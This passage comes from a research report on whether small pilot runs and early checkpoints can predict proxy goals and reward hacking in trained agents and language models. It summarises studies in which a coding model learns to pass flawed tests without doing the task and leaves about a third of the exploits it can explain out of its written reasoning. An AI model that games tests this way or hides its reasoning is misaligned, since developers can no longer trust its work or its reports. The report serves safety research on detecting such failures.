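Brown and Young also used only one seed per agent, one algorithm, one network design and one toy domain, with at most two stages. The model assumes that an object's value is the sum of its features' values, and that researchers know the features in advance. Brown and Young mention that saliency and early goals might matter less after much longer training. In their two-stage runs, the rewarded object changed, whereas a proxy in the main run may arise while the reward stays the same.

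### How many pilots does a design need?

Suppose developers have listed k features that might become proxies. A pilot can train with each feature either fixed, so that it always accompanies the reward, or randomized, so that it doesn't. Trying every combination takes 2^k pilots. Ten features would require 1,024 pilots, or more than 30,000 GPU-hours at the roughly 30 GPU-hours per run that Langosco and colleagues needed.

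Experimenters in other fields have long dealt with this problem by running only some of the combinations. The table shows the options for ten features, with one seed per combination.

| Design | Pilots | What it can miss or confuse |
|---|---|---|
| Every combination | 1,024 | Nothing among the ten features |
| One at a time, from all fixed | 11 | All interactions |
| One at a time, from all fixed and from all randomized | 22 | Interactions that appear only in mixed settings |
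| Small fraction | 16 | Single features with pairs |
| Medium fraction | 32 | Some pairs with other pairs |
| Large fraction | 128 | Pairs with groups of three or more |

The simplest design varies one feature at a time. Developers train one pilot with everything fixed, then another for each feature, with only that feature randomized. This works if each feature acts independently, but fails when two features can replace each other.

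Suppose that the coin in a game is always yellow, at the right-hand end and beside a wall, and that the agent will use either the position or the wall as a proxy if it can, while the colour doesn't matter. A pilot with only the position randomized learns to look for the wall, and a pilot with only the wall randomized learns to run right. When pilots vary one feature at a time like this, they all ignore the coin, so it looks as if no feature makes any difference.

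Developers can reduce this problem by recording which proxy each pilot follows, not only whether it fails. They would then notice that the first pilot now runs to walls. They can also start with every feature randomized and hold one constant at a time. In the example, holding the position or the wall constant brings the failure back, but holding the colour constant doesn't.

Randomizing one feature at a time from an all-fixed setup, and fixing one at a time from an all-randomized setup, takes 2k + 2 pilots for k features, or 22 for ten. This can still miss interactions between features. Suppose a proxy arises if features A and B are both fixed, or if C and D are both fixed. Randomizing any one feature in the all-fixed setup doesn't remove the proxy, because at least one pair is still fixed, and fixing any one feature in the all-randomized setup doesn't produce it. The developers learn that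 randomizing every feature prevents the proxy, but not which features are responsible.

A fractional design changes many features at once and chooses the combinations so that each feature is fixed in half of the pilots and randomized in the other half. The coin example has three features and eight combinations, and a half fraction uses four of them:

| Pilot | Position | Wall | Colour | Seeks the coin? |
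|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fixed | Fixed | Randomized | No |
| 2 | Randomized | Fixed | Fixed | No |
| 3 | Fixed | Randomized | Fixed | No |
| 4 | Randomized | Randomized | Randomized | Yes |

To estimate the effect of a feature, developers compare the two pilots that had it randomized with the two that had it fixed. One of the two pilots with position randomized succeeds, and neither of the two with it fixed does, so the estimated effect of position is 0.5. The estimates for the wall and the colour are also 0.5, even though the colour has no effect. In these four pilots, the colour is randomized exactly when the position and the wall are both randomized or both fixed, so developers can't distinguish an effect of colour from an interaction between position and the wall.

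Larger fractions reduce this confusion. With ten features, 32 pilots are enough to separate the effect of each feature from all interactions between pairs of features, but some of those interactions remain mixed up with each other. Separating them all takes 128 pilots.

Chance differences between pilots also affect a fraction's estimates less. Each estimate from a 16-pilot fraction compares the average of eight pilots with the average of the other eight, while each estimate from the one-at-a-time design compares just two pilots. If results vary between seeds equally in every setting, the one-at-a-time design would need eight seeds per setting, or 88 pilots, to match the fraction's precision.

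Interactions between features are likely enough to matter. In the table of values from Brown and Young's model, red receives 0.33 of the value with a cross and 0.56 with a diamond, so the effect of a colour depends on the shape it appears with. They also tried a simpler version of the model in which training on one feature couldn't affect the value of another. Adding terms for pairs of features to this version reduced its error from 0.177 to 0.161.

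As a practical compromise, developers could first use a 32-pilot fraction to find the three or four features with the largest effects, then train pilots on every combination of those, which takes another 8 or 16. They can then run a sweep to find how often each of these features needs to vary, since "randomized" can mean 1% of levels or all of them. The first step can still discard a feature that matters. For example, a feature has zero average effect if randomizing it helps when a second feature is fixed but does equal harm when the second is randomized.

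## Does a pilot adopt the same proxy as the main run?

The designs in the previous section show which features of the training environment lead pilots to adopt a proxy. To use the result, developers must assume that the main run will respond to those features in the same way. But a difference in seed, size, training length or environments between the pilots and the main run could change the goal. The evidence is best for seed, because researchers have trained hundreds of models that differ only in seed. The evidence on size and training length comes mostly from attempts to predict language models' test scores.

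### A different seed

Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained more than 1,000 agents and tested them in over 10 million episodes. This was feasible because they had simplified the maze task, cutting a training run from about 40 GPU-hours to about 40 GPU-minutes. A trained agent took about 4 steps on average to reach an object, compared with 96 for an agent moving at random, so short episodes indicated competence. The researchers counted how often each agent reached one object before the other. They treated 80% as a full preference because an agent heading for a line also stepped on an invisible object about 20% of the time.

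The seed's apparent effect depended on the test. The first 100 agents differed in whether they preferred a green line or a yellow gem, the choice described earlier. When the line was red, most of the same agents strongly preferred the gem, though several had no preference. Developers who tested only with a red line would have concluded that the seed made little difference.

Some goals were very rare. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one highly capable agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. The effect of the seed is also hard to predict. The researchers trained another 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, and expected no goal misgeneralization because the line is visible in only one colour channel. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents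 split about evenly, and the researchers could not explain why.

Language models can vary in a similar way. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) started with 100 identical copies of BERT, an early language model that had already been trained, and trained each further to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the order of the examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top of BERT. On new examples of the same kind, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%.

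The researchers then tested the models on sentence pairs that a simple shortcut gets wrong. The shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, so "the doctor visited the lawyer" would imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66% and averaged 19%. The models' scores on ordinary examples were nearly identical and gave no indication of how strongly each model relied on the shortcut. This is a shortcut in a classification task, not an agent's goal, but it creates the same difficulty for a forecast.

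However, the seed did not matter for every shortcut. McCoy and colleagues also tried sentences like "the student was stopped by the doctor", followed by the claim that the student stopped the doctor. No model got more than 4% of these right, so a single pilot would have revealed this failure.

*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes later work by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. The models that relied on word overlap and those that used syntax lay in separate basins, regions of low training error with higher error between them. This is some reason to think of a run as a random draw from a few distinct outcomes.

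All 100 models also started from the same pre-trained copy of BERT. McCoy and colleagues conjecture that the models would have varied more if BERT had been retrained each time. A pilot that starts from the main run's pre-trained model would likewise share its starting point with the main run, but a smaller pilot would need a different one.

*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied language models trained from scratch, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was generally stable across seeds. Two of the 50 runs were outliers, and only those two had sudden spikes in training error. Individual answers were less stable. On two science benchmarks, agreement between seeds settled early in training at a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Two runs can therefore have the same average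 score and still answer many questions differently.

Both outliers were among the ten largest models. None of the 40 smaller runs had the same problem, so small pilots alone would have given no reason to expect it. The researchers could recognize the two bad runs with a statistical model fitted to the weights of smaller models, but a reliable prediction required at least 120,000 of the run's 143,000 training steps.

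### How many seeds are enough?

Suppose that one run in five adopts a certain proxy, and that the developers' test always detects it. A single pilot then fails to reveal the proxy with probability 0.8, and five independent pilots all fail to reveal it with probability 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Developers need at least 14 pilots to bring this below 5% (0.8¹⁴ ≈ 4.4%), and many more if the proxy is rarer.

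| Share of runs that adopt the proxy | Chance that five pilots all miss it | Pilots needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |

At the costs that Ramanauskas and Şimşek report, 14 pilots would take about 9 GPU-hours in the simplified maze and 560 in the original.

The same calculation shows that a few clean pilots are weak evidence against a proxy. If five pilots show no sign of a proxy, it could still occur in as many as 45% of runs, because at that rate five pilots would all be clean about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). After 14 clean pilots, the limit is about 19%.

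Even if developers knew exactly what share of runs adopt the proxy, they would not know what the main run will do, because its outcome is also random. If 20% of runs adopt the proxy, the prediction that the main run won't adopt it has a 20% chance of being wrong, however many pilots they train. Predicting that the main run will match a single pilot is less reliable. Both runs adopt the proxy with probability 0.04 and both avoid it with probability 0.64, so they agree 68% of the time. If half of all runs adopt the proxy, they agree only 50% of the time.

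Giving a smaller pilot the same seed as the main run doesn't help. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, point out that the initial weights a seed produces at one model size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. A checkpoint doesn't have this problem, because it comes from the main run.

### A larger model

These calculations assume that pilots adopt the proxy as often as models of the main run's size would, but the rate can change with size. Zhao and colleagues trained small language models on addition problems up to length 35 and tested them at length 40, using hundreds of seeds. One-layer models were perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never solved the longer problems. Among models with eight attention heads per layer, highly successful runs suddenly appeared at three layers. Other runs of that size still failed,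 and the share that succeeded grew gradually as models got larger.

A result that never occurs in small pilots can therefore be common in somewhat larger models. The share of runs with that result may not rise steadily with size. In a counting task, average accuracy fell over some ranges of size, apparently because fewer runs succeeded. Developers can train pilots of several sizes to see whether the share changes, but they can't rule out a threshold above the size of the largest pilot.

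A pilot can't adopt a proxy goal if its network lacks the ability to work out which actions achieve it. Suppose the cheese in every training maze is on the square farthest from the start. An agent could then learn to go to the farthest square, but doing so in a new maze requires comparing the lengths of different routes. A small pilot network that can't do this might learn to recognize the cheese instead. Its developers would see it pursue the intended goal in every test, but a larger main run could still learn to go to the farthest square.

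Training more pilots of the same size wouldn't help, because none of them could adopt the proxy. The competence check wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the small agent solves ordinary levels by looking for the cheese, just as the one-layer models solved addition problems of familiar lengths. Similarly, a small pilot can't adopt a proxy that depends on reasoning about the evaluator, so it can't reveal that proxy in advance.

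The opposite error is also possible. A small pilot may adopt a crude proxy because the intended goal is too difficult for it. For example, a model that can't analyse syntax may have to rely on word overlap. If the main run is large enough to learn the intended goal, the pilot's result would be a false alarm.

### Signs of an ability before it appears

A small model may contain some information about an ability it can't yet use. *Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (Koh, Suk and colleagues, 2025) uses "proxy model" to mean a small stand-in for a large one, which this report calls a pilot. Koh, Suk and colleagues note that reasoning ability often appears reliably only in models with more than 7 billion parameters. On one set of mathematics problems, a 1-billion-parameter model's accuracy was very noisy and tended to fall, while larger models improved steadily on the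 same data.

Their method, rBridge, has a much stronger model write out its reasoning for each problem. The researchers then measure how much probability the small model assigns to each piece of that text, instead of grading the small model's answers. Pieces count for more if the stronger model assigned them higher probability. This is meant to give reasoning steps more weight than formatting details.

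Koh and colleagues then fitted curves that relate this measure in the 1-billion-parameter model to the accuracy of a 13-billion-parameter model. Across six benchmarks, the predictions were off by 1.4 percentage points on average, compared with 3.7 points for predictions from the small model's accuracy. For a 32-billion-parameter model, the average error was 1.5 points. So a pilot can help predict an ability it doesn't reliably show, if researchers choose the right measure.

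But fitting the curves required results from the large model at other amounts of training data. To test whether a curve would still work with different data, the researchers fitted one to a 7-billion-parameter model for each of five benchmarks and applied it to models trained on a second dataset. Four of the five predictions were within 1.5 points, and the fifth was off by 9.7.

Developers could try something similar for goals by writing out the path that an agent pursuing the proxy would take through a distinguishing environment, then measuring how probable each step is under the pilot's policy. This might reveal a tendency too weak to show in the pilot's behaviour. But Koh and colleagues did not test this method, and it would work only for a proxy that someone had already thought of.

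### Predicting scores and predicting goals

Small models can also help developers choose between training datasets. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models on 25 datasets at 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters. Ranking the datasets by the scores of the 150-million-parameter models correctly predicted which of two datasets would be better at 1 billion parameters for about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. Eight methods that extrapolated trends across several sizes did no better for the same amount of computing.

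The results varied widely between benchmarks. On one set of science questions, small models could predict the ranking using about 1/100,000 of the target models' compute. On a set of yes-or-no questions, predictions barely beat chance unless they came from checkpoints of the target models. Rankings were most reliable when the choice of dataset affected the score a lot and the random seed affected it little.

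The same should apply to pilots that compare two sets of training environments. If 10% of runs adopt a proxy in one set and 60% in the other, a modest number of pilots will usually identify the better set. If the shares are 10% and 15%, the ranking will mostly reflect chance unless the developers train hundreds of pilots.

Predicting the score itself is harder. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) trained 16 small models to predict the scores of a 7-billion and a 13-billion-parameter model, using about 1% of the two large models' compute. The predictions were within about 2 percentage points on four benchmarks but off by an average of 6.9 points on four others. On one of those others, the predicted score for the larger model was 52.7%, but it scored 63.8%.

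Predicting benchmark scores is a different task from predicting goals. A benchmark has a fixed set of questions and correct answers, so researchers can give the same test to small and large models. Averaging over thousands of questions also hides many of the differences between seeds. Researchers can't score a goal this way until someone has thought of the proxy and built an environment that distinguishes it from the intended goal.

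An accurate forecast of the training reward doesn't help either. A forecast of 84% accuracy would have been almost exactly right for all 100 BERT models, but it wouldn't have shown which ones relied on word overlap.

Deng and colleagues' forecast of reward hacking is closer to what developers need because it concerned behaviour, but hacks are easier to observe than proxy goals. None of the studies of model size in this section follows a proxy goal from pilot models to a larger main run.

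### A longer run

A pilot that trains for less time than the main run may stop before the main run's proxy has formed, or while the pilot still has a goal that more training would remove. This may not matter much for some purposes, such as ranking datasets. In the DataDecide experiments, partly trained models ranked datasets as well as smaller, fully trained models that had used the same amount of compute. But the ranking can stay the same while every model changes with further training, so this result is not evidence that a partly trained pilot already has its final goal.

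A small pilot trained for as long as the main run may get worse late in training for a reason that doesn't apply to a larger main run. In *PolyPythias*, models of every size trained for the same number of steps. Accuracy fell between steps 10,000 and 100,000 at all sizes except the largest, and the smallest models were affected most.

Developers should therefore choose size and training length together. Magnusson and colleagues trained every model on 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter. Bhagia and colleagues also adjusted the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights, so that it fell over the full length of each small run, as it would in a large one. A pilot made by stopping a long run early would end with a higher learning rate than the finished main run.

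These rules come from language models that learn to predict text. Developers who want to use them for reinforcement learning would have to check whether they also preserve the proxy. At a minimum, they can test each pilot several times near the end of training. If its preferences are still changing, the pilot needs more training before they can treat the result as its final goal.

### Different environments

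A pilot in simplified environments can use much less computing and still learn the same proxy. Ramanauskas and Şimşek used small mazes of a fixed size without dead ends, and gave the objects pure colours. The first agent they trained in these mazes preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as agents in the original task had.

However, the reasons may have been different. In the original task, the agents saw a shrunken version of the image, in which the line was invisible about half the time and the gem was invisible only about 20% of the time. The original agents may have preferred the gem partly because they could see it more often. If a pilot and the main run have the same proxy for different reasons, a change that removes the proxy from the pilot may not remove it from the main run.

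Details that seem irrelevant can also matter. With textured backgrounds, the agents treated red and green lines very differently when the alternative was a yellow gem. With black backgrounds, they treated the two colours much more alike. With grey backgrounds, the difference disappeared, but more agents lost some of their ability to get through the maze. Developers might well remove the textures to save money on a pilot, since the textures have nothing to do with the task.

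Models of different sizes can produce different results even when trained on the same data. Zhao and colleagues took a language model with 0.5 billion parameters, replaced some of its last weights with random ones, and trained it further on mixtures of news text and multiple-choice questions, using 80 seeds for each mixture. When 5% of the data were questions, most models failed to answer in the required format. At 10%, some seeds learned the format and others did not. Above 20%, all of them did at least as well as random guessing.

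A model with 1.5 billion parameters learned the format consistently at 10%. A small pilot trained on this mixture could therefore have failed even though the larger model succeeded. Developers can learn more by training pilots on several mixtures, including some with a larger share of distinguishing levels than they plan for the main run. If a proxy disappears from small pilots only at high shares, a larger model might lose it at a lower share, though nobody seems to have shown this for goals.

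### Pilots as a source of candidates

A pilot can suggest proxies worth testing for even if the main run adopts a different one. If three of 14 pilots run to the far wall instead of the coin, the developers know that their training environments allow this proxy and that their training algorithm can produce it. They can then test checkpoints of the main run for it and add distinguishing levels to the training. If the main run would never have adopted the proxy, they have wasted only the effort spent on the extra levels and tests.

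Pilots that differ in size, seed and environments are useful for collecting candidates, but a forecast needs pilots that resemble the main run as closely as possible. The three pilots that ran to the wall justify testing for that proxy, but they don't show that the main run has a 21% chance of adopting it. Finding no candidates doesn't show that the main run is safe either, because the proxy may be rare or may require an ability that none of the pilots has.

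Someone still has to notice the proxies. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found their unusual agents by giving every agent the same tests and searching the results for outliers. Developers could do the same with randomly generated environments. If two pilots both do well in ordinary levels but head for different places in a new one, at least one of them probably has a goal other than the intended one, even if nobody has described it. But this method can't find a proxy that every pilot shares, because the pilots would all behave alike. The BERT models' failure on passive sentences, for example, would have gone unnoticed without a test that had the correct answers.

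## Do early checkpoints foretell what the same run pursues later?

An early checkpoint comes from the main run, so the goals measured in it predict later ones well if an agent tends to keep the goals it learns first. There is some theoretical reason to expect this. The evidence comes from image classifiers and from language models trained on faulty rewards.

### Why the first feature learned might last

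Neural networks tend to learn simple, strongly predictive features before complicated ones, a tendency called simplicity bias. This bias alone explains only why the network learns those features first. Gradient starvation could explain why they persist. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term for cases where the most frequent features in a class slow down the learning of rarer ones. In one of its examples, a network learned to tell cats from dogs by the light intensity of the pictures. It didn't learn details such as whiskers, which were present but much less frequent.

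The cause is the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. A common loss for a single example is log(1 + e^(−m)), where the margin m measures how strongly the network favours the right answer. The example's pull on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + e^m). This factor is 0.5 when the network has no preference (m = 0). If a simple feature then raises m to 4, the factor falls to 0.018, about 28 times smaller. Every other feature the network could have learnt from this example gets the same weak pull.

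*Gradient Starvation* (2020) demonstrates the effect with a small network that sorts points in a plane into two classes. When no straight line could separate the classes, the network used both coordinates. After a slight shift made them separable by a straight line, it used only the horizontal coordinate.

But an example where the simple feature points to the wrong answer keeps pushing the network towards something better, because at a margin of −4, for instance, the factor is 0.98. Whether an early feature lasts should therefore depend on how many such exceptions the training data contain.

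Similar reasoning applies to agents, because many reinforcement learning algorithms change a policy according to how much better or worse an action turned out than expected. A CoinRun agent that runs right and gets the coin every time does exactly as well as expected, so training changes its policy little. Brown and Young's maze agents kept early preferences even through a second training stage that rewarded a different object.

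The 2022 forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures, without experiments, that training is more likely to end at a simple goal. Such a goal may take fewer parameters to encode, so more settings of the remaining weights would achieve it. This argument concerns where training ends, not what an agent learns first. A comment below the post suggests that the order of learning may matter more.

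### Shortcuts in the first epochs

In image classification, the counterpart of a proxy is a spurious feature, which usually accompanies the right label in training but doesn't determine it. The labels are correct, so in this respect the problem resembles goal misgeneralization more than reward hacking does. A standard test is Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which most waterbirds appear in front of water and most landbirds in front of land.

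By 2021, researchers were already using early training to deal with such features. In one type of method, they trained a network for some epochs (passes through the data), treated the pictures it got wrong as the exceptions, and gave those pictures more weight in a second round of training. *Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (Yang, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2023) points out that choosing when to stop the first round took heavy tuning on data in which someone had already labelled the exceptions.

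They worked out how early the difference should appear. For a two-layer network in its first training steps, they proved that the influence of a class's true feature grows in proportion to

|v_c|² × n_c / n,

and the influence of a spurious feature in proportion to

|v_s|² × (n_cs − n_os) / n.

Here |v_c| and |v_s| are the strengths of the two features in the picture, n is the number of training pictures, and n_c is the number in the class. The number of pictures with the spurious feature is n_cs in this class and n_os in the other. Suppose 950 of 1,000 waterbirds and 50 landbirds appear over water. The water then has more influence than the bird if its squared strength is more than 1.11 times the bird's. With 600 waterbirds and 400 landbirds over water, it would have to be more than five times the bird's.

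When the spurious feature dominates, the network's outputs differ between ordinary pictures and exceptions, where the feature doesn't match the class. Yang and colleagues therefore clustered each class by the network's output after one or two epochs, and sampled the smaller clusters more often for the rest of training. On Waterbirds, accuracy on the group the network handled worst rose from 62.6% to 91.6%. On a set of coloured digits, where colour matched the class in 99.5% of training examples, it rose from 0% to 83.0%.

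The researchers knew the shortcuts in both of these datasets. Their experiment with Restricted ImageNet, a set of photographs in nine broad classes with no known shortcuts, is more relevant to anticipating an unknown proxy. They trained a network from scratch and examined its clusters at epochs 2, 4, 6 and 8. At epoch 8, the insects had split into two visibly different groups, and a map of the image regions that influenced the network showed that it was relying on green leaves. It also mistook many frogs for insects. The network still relied on the leaves at the end of ordinary training, so an early checkpoint had revealed a lasting shortcut that nobody had listed. But this is a single case, and the pictures made it easy for a person to see what the cluster had in common.

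Fazla and Hashemi (2026) found the same order of learning in a later paper on classifiers, *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*. They separated the birds in Waterbirds from their backgrounds by hand and, every few epochs, measured a network's response to the bird alone, the background alone and the whole picture. The response to the background settled much sooner. Their proof that a spurious feature is learned first requires β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the spurious and true features and α is the share of pictures in which the two agree. For two classes of equal size, this is the same kind of condition as Yang and colleagues'. Fazla and Hashemi treat the strengths as unknown, so their condition explains the order of learning but can't predict it for a new dataset.

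After researchers find the groups, they have to decide which differences are faults. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) notes that methods for inferring groups have still needed some labelled validation data to specify which biases to address.

### When the first feature gives way

Qiu, Kuang and Goel question whether networks always learn the shortcut first in *Complexity Matters* (2024). They trained small networks on strings of +1s and −1s. One rule always gave the right label, and an easier rule agreed with it most of the time. In experiments where both rules had a stepwise structure, in which learning the simple parts helps with the harder ones, the networks learned the two rules at the same time. Qiu and colleagues consider this structure closer to real data than simpler rules, and they give an example in which methods that assume networks learn the two rules in separate phases fail completely.

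They also found that an early shortcut does not always determine the final behaviour. Even when the two rules agreed in 99% of examples, the network eventually learned the correct rule perfectly, although the easier rule slowed it down. An early checkpoint that followed the easier rule would have led to the wrong prediction about the final network. However, the network had an unlimited supply of new examples. When data was limited, the delay led to worse final performance.

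One group of neurons kept tracking the easy rule while another group learned the correct one. A probe could therefore have found the easy rule both early and late in training, even though by then the network's answers no longer depended on it in the same way.

*Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports a more lasting bias. When simple features were enough to classify the whole training set, networks effectively forgot the others. In an experiment where the simple feature was a handwritten digit, accuracy on images whose digit no longer predicted the class did not improve late in training.

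The two results are compatible, because Qiu and colleagues' training data included exceptions to the easy rule. For an agent, the equivalent exceptions are distinguishing levels, where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behavior. Further training is therefore more likely to remove an early proxy if the main run includes enough of these levels.

Early behaviour doesn't always last. The tree-chopping agent of Shah and colleagues at first chopped trees no matter how many were left, which reduced its reward, and only later learned to hold back when they were scarce. An inference from an early checkpoint is therefore more trustworthy if the goal it identifies would already earn almost full reward. Developers can estimate this by writing a simple program that pursues the suspected proxy and measuring its return in the training levels.

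### Warning signs before reward hacking

The most detailed forecasts from checkpoints concern reward hacking. In the coding experiment by Beigi and colleagues, the main model was Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct. Its reward was the share of tests that a program passed from an incomplete set with three known weaknesses. The researchers counted a program as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on these tests but less than 0.1 on a complete set not used for the reward. The average score on the complete set peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while the share of hacks rose to about 65%.

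The questions that Beigi and colleagues put to each checkpoint about a fixed set of programs measured three components of what they regard as a single learned capability:

- Correctness self-assessment: can the model judge whether the program does the task?
- Proxy recognition: can it predict whether a limited set of tests would accept the program? ("Proxy" here means the faulty tests, not a goal.)
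- Exploit reasoning: can it explain how the program could pass without doing the task?

Two other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5. Human annotators checked 600 answers and reasoning traces and agreed with about 92% of the models' high-or-low ratings. The first component passed the researchers' threshold near step 27, the second near step 47 and the third near step 103. Sustained hacking, defined as a hacking rate of at least 25% in two evaluations in a row, began near step 164.

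The first onset is a weak warning, because a model that writes honest programs also benefits from being able to judge them. Beigi and colleagues say that a model can use the whole capability cooperatively. Exploit reasoning is a more specific warning, and it appeared about 60 steps before sustained hacking.

To make forecasts, they combined the components into one score, the share of known hacks for which a checkpoint's answers rated at least 4 on all three questions. They then took 200 checkpoints from before sustained hacking began and grouped them by this score and by current hacking rate. The table gives each group's average hacking rate 20 steps later.

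| Current hacking rate | Low score | Middle score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.37 |
| In between | 0.12 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| 15% to 30% | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

Checkpoints that rarely hacked but had a high score later hacked more (0.37) than checkpoints that already hacked fairly often but had a low score (0.25). A developer who watched only the hacking rate would have expected the opposite.

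The score predicts sustained hacking only a short way ahead. A score of 0.55 meant it was about 20 steps away, and a score of 0.35 meant about 40 steps. The score and the hacking rate both rise during training, so a high score may partly reflect how late the checkpoint is. Grouping checkpoints by their current hacking rate removes some of this effect, but perhaps not all. Checkpoints from the same run are also similar to each other, so 200 of them provide less evidence than 200 separate runs would.

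The hacking rate before reinforcement learning begins is even less informative by itself. Deng and colleagues found that a model that hacked more often at the start could take much longer to reach hacking in half its attempts than one that hacked less. The same starting model also reached that point at very different times when they changed the order of the problems, the learning rate or the number of attempts per problem. A checkpoint forecast may therefore fail if developers change the training plan after measuring the checkpoint.

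The most common early fault does not always become the dominant one. In one of Deng and colleagues' environments, most programs that wrongly passed the visible tests were at first honest but incorrect attempts. Programs written to fit those particular tests were much rarer, yet they came to dominate training. Developers who ranked the faults by frequency in an early checkpoint would have ranked test-fitting too low.

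### Asking the model or reading its activations

Beigi and colleagues also had the judges score the reasoning that the model wrote while solving problems. This reasoning revealed less than the model's answers to direct questions. About a third of the exploit mechanisms that the model could explain when asked were absent from its written reasoning, so developers who read only that reasoning could underestimate the risk.

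The model's reasoning about hacked programs changed during training. At step 40, it treated 82% of them as correct solutions. By step 200, it treated only 14% as correct and acknowledged that 74% didn't do the task. An early hack may therefore be an honest mistake that happens to earn reward, even if the same model later produces similar programs knowingly.

The researchers could also predict the three components from the model's activations, and these signals appeared a few steps before the corresponding answers did. Removing all three signals from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, while coding accuracy without a test harness barely changed, falling from 0.61 to 0.59. This is evidence that the signals contribute to hacking, though removing them is an imperfect remedy because it also increased ordinary failures.

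However, the directions that represent these signals came from a checkpoint at step 200, after sustained hacking had begun, and were then applied to earlier checkpoints. Developers in the middle of a first run wouldn't have that later checkpoint. They would have to find the directions in another run, and those directions may not work in a model trained from a different seed or at another size.

### What happened when the reward changed

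Near step 180, when the hacking rate was 0.40 and the combined score was 0.74, Beigi and colleagues split the checkpoint into several branches and trained them under different rewards. They didn't tell the model about any change.

In three branches, two of the three weaknesses in the tests were repaired. Hacking moved to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks after 60 steps. The model got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it started using it more.

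Another branch used the complete tests for the reward. Hacking fell from 0.40 to 0.06 within 20 steps and then to 0.03, but the combined score stayed at about 0.73. When the researchers brought back the faulty reward after 80 steps, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

| Continued training | Effect on hacking | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Original faulty tests | Kept rising towards 0.65 | 0.78 |
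| Complete tests | Fell from 0.40 to 0.03 | 0.71 to 0.73 |
| Random reward | Fell to between 0.04 and 0.07 | Fell towards 0.15 |

The score seems to measure what the model could do if hacking were rewarded. It doesn't measure a goal that the model pursues whatever the reward, because in the branch with the complete tests, a high score went with almost no hacking. The score forecast hacking in the main experiment because hacking was rewarded there. Beigi and colleagues also trained an instruction-tuned Llama 3 model, which had the highest score in its comparison group, 0.82, but a hacking rate of only 0.48. They suggest that safety training partly suppressed the hacking.

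When developers see hacking and correct the reward, they can get a checkpoint that behaves well almost immediately, but the model may hack again if the fault returns. A high hacking score at a checkpoint also doesn't show that the finished model will hack, if the reward is sound from then on.

The comparison of model sizes supports using checkpoints instead of very small pilots. Under the same training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model ended with a score of 0.10 and a hacking rate of 0.08, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 at 7 billion parameters and 0.78 and 0.65 at 14 billion. A 1.5-billion-parameter pilot would therefore have given almost no warning of what the 14-billion-parameter model did, though a 7-billion-parameter pilot would have given warning. Checkpoints avoid this problem because they are the same size as the main run's model. Base models of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families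 all ended with hacking rates between 0.45 and 0.50, so the result wasn't specific to one kind of model.

### Estimating exploits that are still too rare to see

Another approach is to estimate how likely a hack is while it is still too rare to appear in ordinary samples. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried this in 2026 with checkpoints of the language model GPT-OSS-20B. The group used 1,200 programming problems, each with a checker that had one of 26 kinds of known flaw, and trained the model on some kinds and tested it on others. Instead of reinforcement learning, they used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate given answers. Supervised fine-tuning allowed more experiments and gave a more predictable learning curve.

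The researchers used importance sampling. They started the model's reasoning with a few words that made an exploit more likely, let the model finish, and corrected for having chosen those words. If the words were 1,000 times as likely to come from the source they used as from the model, each resulting exploit counted as 1/1,000 of one. The average over enough samples gives the right probability of an exploit, provided the source doesn't omit or undersample openings that lead to exploits.

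To get suitable openings, the researchers trained a second copy of the model on exploits without reasoning, then had it write reasoning for the same problems. Its openings seemed like text the original model might write, and they still led to exploits fairly often. At the first checkpoint, its 100-word openings led to exploits in 18.6% of attempts, compared with 0.9% for openings written by a Claude model.

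Over the first 15 steps, the estimates were still too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000. At the first checkpoint, the method estimated an exploit rate of about 3 in a billion, while direct sampling gave about 3 in 10,000. The estimates approached the measured rate only when exploits were common enough to count directly. Developers who trusted an early estimate would have concluded that exploits were practically impossible.

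The failure occurred because the openings EleutherAI's researchers used led the model to exploit the checker on purpose, which was not how it mostly happened at first. At step 15, the reasoning that accompanied 62.5% of the successful exploits contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass". By step 44, that share had fallen to 16.7%. The researchers describe the early exploits as looking accidental and the later ones as deliberate. The change resembles the one in Beigi and colleagues' experiment, where the model at first mistook hacked programs for correct ones.

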